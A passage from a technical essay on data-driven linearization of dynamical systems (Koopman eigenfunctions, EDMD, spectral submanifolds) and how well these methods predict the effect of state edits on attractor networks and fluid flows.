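where sign(h) is 1 for positive h and −1 for negative h. This is also a single linear propagator with a discontinuous observable, because sign(h) never changes from one step to the next. It predicts the permanent effect of −1.72 correctly. But it makes the move between attractors too fast, with an effect of −1.67 after three steps instead of −1.28.

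Better accuracy near the boundary requires observables that become very large there. Haller and Kaszás (2024), in *Data-Driven Linearization of Dynamical Systems*, show that at least one of the basic eigenfunctions generally blows up at the boundary of a basin. In the tanh network, a small h grows by a factor of 1.5 per step while the eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.394 is multiplied by 0.394, so near zero the eigenfunction is roughly proportional to h⁻²·³. Halving the distance to the boundary makes it almost five times as large, and the effect of any error in its coefficient grows by the same factor. Monfared, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities*, discuss how to match eigenfunctions across such singularities, so that local recordings can give a consistent global model.

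The modeler also has to find the boundary between basins. For one unit it is the point zero, but for 256 units it is typically a curved 255-dimensional surface. A modeler who can run the network can label each sampled state by the attractor it settles into, then train a classifier on the labels. There may be many basins (2ⁿ for n stored bits), but n yes-or-no observables are enough to label them. A wrong label causes an error as large as the distance between the attractors.

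*Data-driven Koopman mode approximation* (2026) learns such labels without being given them, by training neural networks to approximate the dominant eigenfunctions of the Duffing oscillator. The flat parts of these functions roughly match the two basins. EDMD with polynomials of degree up to 3 or 6 failed on the same task, mainly because polynomials can't represent a jump. The neural networks' match is only qualitative, so it is least informative for edits that land close to the basin boundary.

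### Giving up linearity

The poor EDMD forecasts at w = 1.5 came more from repeated multiplication by K than from the choice of observables. The first row of that K gives h′ ≈ 1.40h − 0.53h³. If we compute h³ from h at every step instead of using K's forecast of it, this rule has attractors at ±0.868. It correctly predicts that the effect of subtracting 0.8 fades, and it predicts a permanent effect of −1.74 from subtracting 1.0, close to the true value of −1.72. But the model is now nonlinear, so we can no longer reuse Kᵏ, which is also the drawback of lifting again during a rollout.

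Spectral submanifolds apply the same idea to systems with many variables. Near a fixed point, the slowest modes of the linearised system span a flat subspace. The spectral submanifold is the smoothest curved surface that is tangent to this subspace at the fixed point and contains every trajectory that starts on it. Nearby trajectories approach it quickly if the remaining modes decay fast. Researchers fit the shape of the surface and a nonlinear polynomial rule for how the few coordinates on it change over time.

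Haller and Kaszás use this picture to explain why DMD sometimes works. After the fast modes have died out, DMD approximates the linear part of the motion on the slow surface near one fixed point. They argue that the usual explanation, that the observables span an invariant subspace, almost never applies to observables chosen in practice. An edit usually pushes the state off the slow surface, so a DMD model of the slow motion may miss the first few steps of the effect.

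Cenedese, Axås and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Prediction of Non-Linearizable Dynamics via Spectral Submanifolds*, tested the method on a simulated flow past a cylinder with 76,876 variables. The flow moves from an unstable steady state to a cycle in which vortices form behind the cylinder. They trained a two-dimensional model on eight trajectories, and its average error on a ninth was 3.86% of the cycle's amplitude. This accuracy required polynomial terms up to degree 11. A cubic model had the right steady state and cycle, but its error was 117%, mostly because its oscillation was out of phase with the simulated one. DMD fitted the training trajectories very accurately, but its forecasts grew without limit and never reached the cycle.

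Kaszás, Cenedese and Haller (2022), in *Dynamics-based machine learning of transitions in Couette flow*, modeled the flow that Page and Kerswell had studied. At a Reynolds number of 135, a single two-dimensional model contained all three steady states and the transitions between them. Two of these states first appear in a saddle-node bifurcation just above a Reynolds number of 134.5, and a one-dimensional model whose coefficients depend on the Reynolds number captured this bifurcation.

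Kaszás and colleagues ran a test that resembles an intervention experiment. They started 50 simulations from random states at a distance of 0.01 from the unstable state and compared them with the forecasts. The forecasts were qualitatively right as long as the starting state was not too far from the surface. Above a Reynolds number of 145, no two-dimensional model could describe the whole transition from the unstable state to the new cycle, so they modelled only the part near the cycle and estimated that the rest would need four dimensions.

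These results are stronger than any DMD has achieved in systems with several steady states, but they may not carry over to trained networks. The theory assumes smooth dynamics, which excludes networks with ReLU units. It also assumes that external forcing is moderate and consists of a few regular frequencies, which is not true of a sequence of words. The theory is more likely to suit a memory network between inputs, when a few slow directions determine which attractor the network reaches.
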